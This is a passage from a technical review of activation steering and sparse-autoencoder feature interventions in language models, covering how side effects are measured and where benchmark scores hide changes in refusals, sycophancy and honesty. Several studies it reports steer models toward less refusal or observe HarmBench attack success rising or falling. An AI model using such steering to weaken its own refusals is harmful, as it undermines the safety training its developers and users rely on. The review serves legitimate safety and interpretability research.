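| Model | Stability, clean vs messy | p | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy | p |
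|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | <0.001 | 3.49 vs 4.01 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | <0.001 | 0.682 vs 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 | 0.13 | 0.433 vs 0.450 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 | 0.28 | 0.209 vs 0.281 | <0.001 |

Only GPT-2-small improved on both measures, and its improvement in collateral lost statistical significance under the strictest correction for multiple tests, and also when Duan raised the strength from 1 to 2. In Pythia, the clean features were more stable but also had larger effects on the output, so the two groups weren't well matched. The collateral improvement in Gemma was statistically significant but only 4%. The best evidence that screening can reduce collateral spread comes from Llama, where the spread was 26% lower for the clean features and the two groups' effects on the output were almost equal in size.

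In Gemma and Llama, even the clean features have low stability scores, around 0.2, which means the same push moved the output in largely different directions in different passages.

Duan ran no benchmarks, so none of this measures a loss of ability. The steering was also very weak. If his scale is comparable to the one Soo and colleagues used on the same Gemma model and layer, his edits were about a fiftieth of the strength at which MMLU scores began to fall in their experiments. He also edited only the final token, so there were no later tokens to which attention could carry the change. His results support the idea that a single edit spreads to other features and that the spread is partly predictable, but whether this spread damages reasoning is still untested.

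### Activations outside the normal range

A model's layers learn from the activations that real text produces. Steering can create activations that no text would produce, such as a feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and training does not ensure that later layers handle these sensibly.

Changing one feature can affect unrelated abilities partly because the steering vector can be large. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a Qwen model with a vector of length 1,000, while the model's activations averaged about 840 in length on the tokens it was writing. The steered activations were 1.57 times as long as normal. Models like Qwen rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so everything else in the activation would reach the next layer at about 64% of its usual strength. This would affect every ability that depends on the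 stream, whichever feature the researcher had chosen.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of the out-of-range explanation in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that normal activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and that the model becomes less reliable as steering moves activations away from that surface. To test this, they gave Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions with two matched answers, one expressing a target concept and the other its opposite. They measured the model's preference for the concept by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They used the sum of the probabilities to measure what they call utility, reasoning that a model which still does the task should give one of the two answers.

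Preference changed roughly in proportion to steering strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Curves derived from the surface assumption usually explained more than 95% of the variance in these results.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters and could fit almost any smooth hump. Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to the surface, and acknowledge that the assumption may fail for very large or diverse models. Utility can also fall when the model gives a good answer in different words. Their experiments tested steering vectors and weight changes, not SAE features.

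Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost certainly matches no activation that any prompt could produce. They reasoned that prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift is almost certain to miss all of them. They also searched for matching prompts in three open models and found none. But the theorem applies to shifts of any size, so it can't explain why weak steering is usually harmless and strong steering isn't. An explanation of that difference has to include how far steering moves the activation from normal ones.

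A more direct test is to move activations by two different routes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) did this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days form a ring, for example, a straight line from Monday to Friday crosses the empty middle. The study found that steering along a curve fitted to normal activations produced outputs more like the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. This is good evidence that the route matters on simple tasks with an obvious structure, but natural-looking output doesn't show that the model's general capability is intact.

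### Features that perform a function

The model may use some features for many topics. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "value-like" features, which represent fixed information such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For example, a feature that helps with copying does so whether the word is "apple" or "car".

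They looked for pointer-like features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. The four tasks were copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, assigning a label defined in the prompt, applying a rule about invented words, and translating a word after seeing a few examples. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and this held across different prompts. Between 4 and 78 features qualified for each combination of task and SAE.

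The researchers then set all the selected features for a task to zero at the final token of the prompt, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. They tested only examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. In one SAE, removing nine features cut accuracy on the labelling task to 18.4%. As a control, they removed 20 different sets of nine other features with similar activity, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. The selected features did more damage than the controls in all 12 combinations, with losses from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

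Some of these features serve more than one task. In the SAE just described, the reported overlap implies that four of the five copying features were also among the nine labelling features. None of the pointer-like features were among those the researchers selected for facts about cities and countries.

If steering disturbs features like these, it could lower scores on tests on unrelated topics. Multiple-choice exams, for example, require the model to match an answer to its letter in the prompt. Damage to that operation might be one reason the steered Phi-3 Mini chose option C so often, but this is a guess.

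Hoang and colleagues don't show that ordinary steering disrupts unrelated abilities. They removed features rather than amplifying them, in one small model, and measured accuracy on the tasks they had used to select the features. They didn't test whether changing a feature with an unrelated label, such as refusal, also disrupts copying or labelling.

### Why a feature's contexts don't predict what steering it does

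Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. These passages are evidence of what activates the feature, but the effect of steering it depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers respond to that direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* notes in its subtitle that such a label may describe when a feature is active without describing anything it controls.

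The passages behind the label also contain no evidence about what a push does where the feature is normally inactive.

A feature's effect can vary even among contexts where it is normally active. Hoang and colleagues removed features one at a time, in up to 64 contexts where each was active, and compared the changes in the logits. Only three of 239 pointer-like selections (a feature selected for two tasks counts twice) changed the logits in a consistent direction. This variation makes sense for copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words.

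The value-like features were hardly more consistent. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and those of other languages in another.

The exact counts depend on the thresholds chosen for each category, and more than half of the features in both groups fitted none of the categories. Still, a correct label for a feature leaves most of its effect on the output unknown. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that steering can damage behaviour the researcher meant to preserve, even after the researcher has located the concept.

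## How is a loss of general ability measured?

Researchers measure a loss of general ability in five main ways: accuracy on benchmarks, loss on ordinary text, divergence between the model's outputs before and after the intervention, another model's ratings of its writing, and the number of individual answers that change. The same intervention can do well on one measure and badly on another. Farrell and colleagues compared SAE clamping with RMU, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights. At a similar level of unlearning, clamping raised the loss on ordinary web text less than RMU did but lowered accuracy more on unrelated multiple-choice questions.

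### Benchmark accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It measures ability directly, but only the abilities someone chose to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that researchers usually check side effects on a few hand-picked metrics.

Two papers may also score MMLU accuracy differently. One method, used in *EvoMU* (2026), takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Another lets the model write a response and checks whether it wrote the right letter, so the model can give an invalid answer, which is impossible with the first method.

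The measured loss also depends on which questions are counted. Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that the original model got right in all 24 orders of the four options. Their target questions came from WMDP-bio, the biology part of a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), the filter left 172 of its 1,273 questions for one small Gemma model and 522 for another. The filter removes most lucky guesses, so a wrong answer after steering is good evidence that steering damaged something in the model. But it also removes questions that test what the model knows less firmly, which may be the knowledge it loses first. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead calculates scores over all 1,273 questions, so its percentages are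 not directly comparable with those from the filtered set.

### Loss on ordinary text

A language model gives a probability to every token of an existing text. The cross-entropy loss over T tokens is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The added loss is the model's average loss per token, L, with steering minus L without it. Perplexity is e^L, so an added loss of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10.5%. This measurement needs no answer key, and because it uses every token, it can detect disturbances too small to change the model's answer to an exam question.

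Perplexity is an average, so gains can offset losses. If steering halves the probability of one correct token and doubles that of another, perplexity stays the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) make this point about models compressed by storing weights with fewer bits or removing some of them. They argue that symmetric noise in the log-probabilities can leave perplexity unchanged while the model's writing gets worse. Ordinary text also consists largely of tokens that are easy to predict, so a model can lose much of its arithmetic ability with little change in its average loss.

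The kind of text matters most for conditional clamps, which do nothing where the feature is inactive. Farrell and colleagues selected features that were rarely active on ordinary text, which nearly guaranteed that clamping them would add little loss on web text. This may explain why the loss results did not match the multiple-choice results.

SAE researchers often rescale the increase in loss and report it as "loss recovered", which compares the damage from the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. This can make substantial damage look small. For example, if the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.5 scores 95%, even though the correct token is now about 40% less probable on average.

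Another variant measures the unsteered model's loss on text that the steered model wrote. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses this loss to estimate how natural the steered text is. In that paper, the unsteered model had a system prompt favouring the target behaviour, so the loss reflects both naturalness and the target effect. For two of the steering methods, the loss was lowest near the best steering strength. Repetitive text can also have a low loss, because it is easy to predict.

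### Divergence between outputs

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token without steering and q its probabilities with steering, both after the same text. Two common measures of the difference are

KL divergence = Σ p · log(p/q)

total variation = ½ · Σ |p − q|

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 before steering and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 after it. The most likely token has changed from the first to the second. The total variation is 0.15 and the KL divergence is about 0.05. Neither measure depends on which token was correct, so gains and losses don't cancel as they do in perplexity.

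Total variation is easier to interpret. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of tokens where the model's first choice changed was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. So a total variation of 0.02 meant roughly 2% of first choices had changed.

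KL divergence is harder to interpret. A small disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, but KL grows with ε². The number of changed choices is therefore proportional to the square root of KL, with a ratio that varied fourfold across Felicio's models and texts. When she compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, the one with the lower KL had more changed choices in 11% of cases, while the one with the lower total variation had more in 1%.

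It's unclear whether the 1.05 figure also applies to steering. Felicio's explanation relies on the fact that compression increased the gap between the leading tokens about as often as it decreased it, whereas a steering vector pushes in a chosen direction.

Unlike a compressed model, a steered model is supposed to differ from the original in some respects, so divergence is a useful measure of side effects only on text unrelated to the target. Even on that text, a switch to a synonym counts the same way as a switch to a wrong number.

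### Ratings by another model

A second language model can rate the steered model's writing for coherence or general quality. MT-Bench, for example, has 80 two-part questions, and the rating model scores each answer out of ten. This can detect rambling, ignored instructions and nonsense, which a multiple-choice test misses because the model only chooses among given answers.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) compares two unlearning methods, GA and SCRUB, whose side effects look equal on MMLU but not on MT-Bench. Both left the model scoring 99.46% on a set of MMLU questions, but their MT-Bench scores were 7.39 and 6.51. That gap is several times the standard deviation between runs (0.13).

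The ratings are noisy. Dutta and colleagues found that one compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 6.86, higher than the original's 6.52, and they attributed this to noise in the rating model. The scores can also understate damage. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 0.4 points below the original, but when they read its answers they found clear failures. For example, when asked to list only books published after 1980, the compressed model included some from 1954.

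A coherence rating also doesn't measure correctness. A fluent, well-organised solution with the wrong final number may get full marks, especially if the rating model can't solve the problem either. (The later discussion of experiments on several features covers how closely coherence and accuracy move together.) And a model steered to mention bridges will seem less coherent to a reader who doesn't know that the mentions are intended.

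### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Steering breaks 100 of those answers and repairs 100 that were wrong. The score is 60% before and 60% after, so the measured loss is zero. Yet 200 answers have changed, and one in six of the questions the model used to get right is now wrong. With B for broken answers, R for repaired ones and N for all questions,

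change in accuracy = (R − B)/N

share of answers flipped = (R + B)/N

Researchers need the answers to each question, before and after, to compute the second number. The two accuracy scores aren't enough.

Dutta and colleagues found that, across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

A disturbance can repair nearly as many answers as it breaks, even though each question has one right option and three wrong ones. This is because a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so they change more easily. In one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. At those rates, 30 correct answers and 53 wrong ones would change on the 1,000 questions above. If a third of the 53 became correct by chance, accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although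 83 answers had changed.

Some balanced flips aren't damage. Flips are most common where the two leading options were almost tied, and replacing one lucky guess with another is no loss of ability. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning. But for the larger models they also found that more flips on MMLU went with bigger losses on MT-Bench, which suggests that flips aren't just reshuffled guesses. Farrell's filter helps because an answer that was right in all 24 orders before the intervention is unlikely to have been a guess. A matched random control would show how many flips any disturbance of the same size produces.

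### The side-effect ratio in CorrSteer

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, combine the two counts into one number:

side-effect ratio = newly wrong answers / all changed answers

By "changed" they mean broken or repaired. Their published ratios fit only if a switch from one wrong answer to another is left out.

CorrSteer is a method for raising benchmark scores. It looks for SAE features that are more active when the model answers correctly, and adds their decoder directions while the model writes its answer. The strength for each feature is its average activation on correctly answered questions. The method has three variants:

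- **S** uses a single feature, the one with the highest positive correlation in any layer.
- **A** uses the most positively correlated feature in every layer except the first, which gives 25 features in Gemma 2 2B.
- **P** starts with the features in A and keeps only those that raise accuracy on a validation set when added one at a time.

These are the results on MMLU with Gemma 2 2B. The CorrSteer figures are averages over five runs, so a ratio can differ slightly from one calculated from the average counts.

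| Method | Broken | Repaired | Repaired minus broken | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrSteer-S | 50 | 175 | 125 | 0.25 |
| CorrSteer-P | 131 | 570 | 439 | 0.19 |
| CorrSteer-A | 182 | 697 | 515 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,108 | 1,616 | 508 | 0.41 |

Accuracy alone does not show how many correct answers an intervention makes wrong. CorrSteer-A and fine-tuning produced almost the same net gain in correct answers, but fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers into wrong ones.

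The results for Llama 3.1 8B are close to the example with 100 broken and 100 repaired answers. CorrSteer-A broke 264 answers and repaired 299, so the ratio of broken answers to all broken or repaired answers was 0.47. MMLU accuracy rose from 61.4% to 61.7%. The S and P variants had ratios of 0.49 and 0.47.

The ratio has two weaknesses of its own. It hides the amount of change, because one broken answer out of two scores the same as 1,000 out of 2,000. On MMLU-Pro, CorrSteer-A and fine-tuning had similar ratios, 0.44 and 0.46, although fine-tuning broke 357 answers and CorrSteer-A only 40. It also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Suppose an intervention replaces a random selection of answers with random other options on a four-option test. If the model's original accuracy is a, the expected ratio is

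a / (a + (1 − a)/3)

That is about 0.76 for a model that starts at 52% accuracy and 0.96 for one that starts at 90%. The damage is the same, but the stronger model has fewer wrong answers that can become right.

A bigger problem with the name is that the MMLU ratios don't measure an unrelated ability. Cho and colleagues selected features on training questions from a benchmark and counted broken answers on test questions from the same benchmark. The steering was meant to raise MMLU scores, so the ratios show how reliably it did that, and a broken answer is a failure of the target effect.

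Two other experiments in the paper come closer to such a test. In one, Cho and colleagues applied features selected for one benchmark to another. Most scores rose, perhaps because the tests share a multiple-choice format, but features selected on one part of the BBQ bias test lowered MMLU-Pro from 14.0% to 11.0%. In the other, they steered Gemma 2 2B with refusal features and checked MMLU. At the normal strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46% to 60% and MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. Refusals of safe prompts, which MMLU does not measure, rose from 2% to 22%. They report only net MMLU accuracy, which may also hide answers that changed from right to wrong if a similar number changed from wrong to right.

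### A score with a limit on side effects

Researchers can set a limit on side effects and measure the largest target effect possible within it, instead of reporting the two separately. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare how well different SAEs support unlearning.

They adapt Farrell's method. For each SAE they discard features that are active too often on Wikipedia text, with a cut-off of either 0.1% or 1%. From the rest they take the 10 or 20 features most often active on hazardous biology text, and clamp them to −25, −50, −100 or −200 wherever they are active. That makes 16 settings per SAE. The score is

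the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the settings with MMLU accuracy above 0.99

A lower value means more of the target knowledge is gone. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) reports one minus this value, so higher is better.

Karvonen and colleagues apply the 0.99 limit to only four of MMLU's 57 subjects: high-school US history, high-school geography, college computer science and human aging. They keep only questions that the original model answers correctly in every order of the options, so newly correct answers can't offset newly wrong ones. But none of the four subjects is biology, so an SAE can get an excellent score by removing harmless biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind. The questions also don't require long answers. And because every setting clamps at least 10 features together, the score can't be used to tell which of them caused the damage.

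Taking the best of 16 settings also favours settings that scored well by chance on these particular questions. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, and chose the strength with the largest target effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit. He then tested the chosen settings on new questions. Only 37.5% passed with a limit of 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points. To pass, a setting also had to keep its target effect, and he estimated losses cautiously, so failing didn't necessarily mean a large loss. Still, a setting that barely meets a tight limit on the questions used to choose it may well exceed it on others.

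### One token or a long answer

Small errors caused by steering can accumulate over a long answer. An MMLU answer is often a single token, while a solution to a GSM8K problem may take hundreds, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. If steering adds a 1% chance at each step of a mistake that makes the final answer wrong, a one-step answer avoids such a mistake 99% of the time and a 100-step answer only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real mistakes aren't independent and models sometimes correct them.

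Benchmarks also differ in how many tokens are steered. CorrSteer starts at the last token of the prompt and steers every token after it. An MMLU answer involves one steered position, while Cho and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens for GSM8K. CorrSteer-A raised Gemma's MMLU score by 3.3 points but lowered its GSM8K score from 54% to an average of 40%, even with features selected for GSM8K. Steering made 326 correct answers wrong and 42 wrong answers right. The standard deviation between runs was 24 points, so steering probably reduced accuracy severely in some runs and barely affected it in others.

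In the refusal experiment, when Cho and colleagues doubled the normal steering strength, refusals of harmful requests fell from 60% to 7.5%. They describe the model as having broken down, yet its MMLU score was only 2.3 points below its unsteered level.

The difficulty of the questions matters as well as the length of the answers. Dutta and colleagues found that two compression schemes flipped 12–30% of answers on GSM8K but only 2–4% on TriviaQA, where the model also writes its own answers but the questions are easier. GSM8K combines long answers with hard steps, which makes it a more sensitive test than either property alone would.

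### Answers that aren't valid

A steered model may reply to a four-option question with stray punctuation or an off-topic remark instead of a letter. If it gives a valid letter on 60 of 100 questions and 45 of those letters are correct, its accuracy is 75% when invalid answers are dropped and 45% when they are counted as wrong. Dropping them is a mistake, because an intervention could then raise the model's score by preventing it from giving valid answers to hard questions.

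Constrained decoding, which forces the model to choose one of the permitted answer letters, helps to distinguish a loss of knowledge from a failure to follow the answer format. As a control, Cho and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with randomly chosen features. The steered model scored 6.3% on MMLU when it could write anything and 28.7% when it had to pick a letter. The unconstrained score is far below the 25% expected by chance because many answers were invalid. The constrained score is barely above chance, so steering impaired more than the model's ability to follow the format.

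Format can also inflate gains. The unsteered Gemma model scored 52.2% on MMLU when it wrote freely and 55.4% when it had to pick a letter. CorrSteer-A reached 56.3% in the same run, so better formatting alone could account for about three quarters of the gain. Cho and colleagues argue against this reading because they still got 55.1% after removing the features related to formatting. But that is slightly below the unsteered model's 55.4%, so it doesn't settle the matter. The MMLU-Pro results point towards format, since CorrSteer-A raised the score by 3.6 points when the model wrote freely but by only 0.7 points under constrained decoding.

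The safest practice is to keep every question in the denominator, count invalid answers as wrong, and report the share of invalid answers next to the score. Refusals should be counted separately, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. For multiple-choice tests, researchers should report both the score with free answers and the score when the model is restricted to the listed options. Long answers can't be restricted this way, so a solution that never reaches a final number has to count as wrong. Researchers should also state the length limit, because a steered model that rambles will hit it more often.

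## Can benchmark scores hold while other behaviour changes?

Steering can leave a model's MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged while it changes which requests the model refuses, how much it flatters users, or which political opinions it agrees with. Capability benchmarks measure whether a model finds the right answer, so they reveal little about these other behaviours. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier papers on steering and related methods. Eight tested fluency or general abilities, but only two tested behaviour closely related to the target, and none tested whether that behaviour held up under adversarial or otherwise unusual inputs.

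### Steering during fine-tuning

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between benchmark scores and other behaviour. The researchers used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Preventative steering adds a trait's vector while the model is fine-tuned on data that would teach it the trait, instead of subtracting the vector when the model is later used. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should build less of it into the weights. Once the vector is removed, the model should show less of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had recommended this method because it preserved MMLU accuracy, but they had not checked whether it affected refusals.

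Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data for each trait, at steering strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. Within each series of strengths, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points, and coherence ratings stayed flat or rose slightly. They also measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Attack success is the share of these requests that the model fulfils, so lower is safer. These are the results for the hallucination vector, in percent:

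| Model | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The intervention was meant to prevent hallucination, but it changed refusals far more. Attack success fell by 39 to 85 points, while the models still hallucinated most of the time. Most of the fall had happened by a strength of 1.25, where all three models still had hallucination scores above 96%.

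The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled on another test, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the smaller Qwen model, attack success fell from 20% to 14%, while the XSTest share rose slightly. In the larger Qwen model, attack success ended at 48%, where it had started, and the XSTest share rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues describe the sycophancy shifts as small, which is accurate for most of them but not for this 17-point rise on XSTest.

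Each result comes from a single run and has no confidence interval. Chance could explain a shift of two or three points, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 39 points or more in all three models.

### Why an improvement is still a side effect

The drop in harmful requests fulfilled is a side effect, even though it seems welcome, because the researchers were trying to reduce hallucination and could not have detected the change in refusals from the trait score or MMLU. There are also practical reasons not to treat it as purely beneficial.

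The improvement may not extend to other requests or other intervention strengths. On XSTest, the smaller Qwen model still fulfilled roughly 25–30% of unsafe requests after HarmBench attack success had fallen close to zero, and the larger one fulfilled 37–43%. In Llama, HarmBench attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose again at higher strengths.

A model can refuse harmful requests more often by refusing everything more often, as Phi-3 Mini did when O'Brien and colleagues amplified its refusal feature. XSTest was designed to detect exaggerated refusals, but Tang and colleagues report results only for its unsafe prompts, so their results don't show whether the steered models also refused harmless requests.

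Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data weakened refusals and that steering may have counteracted this, which could explain part of the improvement. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama's attack success was 61% with the hallucination data but 8% with the sycophancy data, and both Qwen models showed a similar gap. Possibly the hallucination data taught the models to answer whatever they were asked, and the vector supplied this tendency along with hallucination, so training did not need to build in either. Tang and colleagues didn't measure attack success before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether steering made the models safer than they originally were or only limited the harm from fine-tuning.

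### Side effects across many kinds of behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on a much wider range of behaviour in *SteeringSafety*. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All five methods derive a direction from contrasting examples, without an SAE. Two remove the direction from the activations and three add it. The researchers steered the models towards less hallucination, less social bias and, to test how robust their safety training is, less refusal.

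For each target, the researchers measured what happened to all the other behaviours, using 18 datasets in total. They call the typical size of these changes entanglement:

entanglement = √( (1/n) · Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

The sum covers the n datasets that don't belong to the target. Suppose n is four, and steering leaves three scores unchanged and lowers the fourth by 12 points. The squared changes are 0, 0, 0 and 144. Their mean is 36, so the entanglement is the square root of that, 6 points. The plain average change would be 3 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and treats gains and losses alike.

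The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. Social behaviour covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and trying to prolong conversations. Honesty covers common misconceptions and whether the model quietly alters an opinion it was asked to rephrase.

| Steering target | Reasoning | Honesty | Moral judgement | Social behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
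| Less refusal | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Less hallucination | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| Less bias | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Steering barely changed scores on the reasoning tests, but in the worst case it made a social behaviour score 76% worse, a side effect that the reasoning tests alone would not have revealed.

Divergence between outputs was also a poor indicator of side effects. Before running these tests, Siu and colleagues discarded every setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. But they calculated the divergence at a single token position, and the settings that passed could still change social behaviour considerably. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, so the filter did exclude some of the worst settings.

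Their tests don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning is robust to steering. The reasoning questions were multiple choice with single-token answers, so errors could not build up from one token to the next. A separate test used documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but it was also multiple choice. Llama scored 26% on it before steering, about the same as guessing, so the test could not have shown much of a drop.

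The social behaviour scores are also imprecise. Each of the four tests has about 110 prompts, and another language model judged the answers. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends rather than exact measurements.

### Harmful and beneficial changes

Entanglement treats a change for the better the same as a change for the worse. Siu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

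entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

Harm² is the mean of the squared changes for the worse, with every improvement counted as zero. Benefit² is calculated the same way for improvements, with changes for the worse counted as zero. Both measures exclude political opinions, where neither direction is better.

Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were exactly zero. Harmful changes were 52% of all cases, or 60% if the zeros are left out, but they made up 84.3% of the squared entanglement. Their share of the squared entanglement is higher because they tended to be larger, and squaring magnifies the difference. Suppose steering lowers three scores by 6, 1 and 1 points and raises two others by 2 points each. The squares of the harmful changes add up to 38 and those of the beneficial changes to 8, so the harmful changes are 60% of the cases but 83% of the squared total.

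If every change had equal weight, the reported figures would imply that a typical harmful change was about 1.9 times as large as a typical beneficial one.

This imbalance doesn't prove that steering is inherently harmful, because a model that already does well on a test has more room to get worse than to improve. Before steering, for example, the models fulfilled fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so that score could hardly improve. Many of the 515 harmful changes may also be too small to distinguish from noise, although noise alone would produce harmful and beneficial changes of similar size.

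Harm outweighed benefit in 17 of the 18 combinations of steering target and affected behaviour. In the other, reducing refusal mostly improved the honesty scores.

A target score can also miss side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

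### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only what it is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, each of which needs its own test:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps that related behaviour when the inputs are unusual or adversarial.

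In one of their experiments, the researchers steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what the models learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the US men's college basketball championship in 1994. If the supplied text names Duke as the 1994 champion, the target effect is for the steered model to answer Duke when asked who won that year. With no text, it should still answer Arkansas, which tests control specificity. To test robust specificity, the researchers supplied a distracting text, such as a statement that Kentucky won in 1996. The model should still answer Arkansas, because this text doesn't answer the question.

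They tested five steering methods on four models. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering with the simplest method, a steering vector computed as the difference between two averages.

| Model | Text contradicts memory (target) | MMLU (general) | GSM8K (general) | No text (control) | Distracting text (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 55 → 62 | 45 → 45 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
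| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 62 → 60 | 19 → 21 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 49 → 44 | 31 → 30 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 29 → 24 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Steering had its intended effect in all four models. With 500 questions per test, the smaller changes in the next three columns could be due to chance. Scores fell much more on questions with a distracting text, and three of the models answered almost none of these correctly after steering. The other four methods also lowered scores on these questions in every model, by 10 to 25 points.

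The GSM8K result for Gemma is uninformative. Gemma scored zero before steering because it didn't follow the required answer format, so its score couldn't fall.

General ability can also drop while control specificity holds, so a test of one kind of specificity can't replace a test of another. Another method, which trains the steering vector directly on example answers, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 55% to 28% and its GSM8K score from 45% to 28%, but the same model answered slightly more questions correctly when it had no text.

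Steering a model toward a harmless aim, such as being more truthful or refusing fewer harmless requests, can weaken its resistance to harmful requests. This happened in several 2026 studies, including *Steering Externalities* and an experiment by Goyal and Daumé.

### Is some related change inherent in the target effect?

Perhaps not every related change should count as damage. If a researcher makes a model trust supplied text more, the model will presumably trust irrelevant text more too. On this view, the losses in the basketball example are part of the change the researcher requested.

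Whether that is right depends on how the researcher describes the target. "Rely more on the text" might include being distracted by it, but "follow the text when it answers the question" does not. A model can treat it as true that Kentucky won in 1996 without using that to answer a question about 1994.

The steering vectors in this experiment had little chance of separating useful trust in a text from indiscriminate trust. Whenever an example included a text, the text answered the question, so following it was always right. Goyal and Daumé also included examples meant to preserve related behaviour, but these were questions with no text. Five ways of building a vector from such examples failed to separate the two kinds of trust, but this doesn't show that they are inseparable.

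A better test is to produce the same target effect in the same model by different means. If a side effect disappears or reverses, the target effect doesn't require it. Siu and colleagues found that two steering methods both made Llama 3.1 8B considerably less likely to invent facts. One also made it less likely to contradict a text it had been given, while the other made it more likely.

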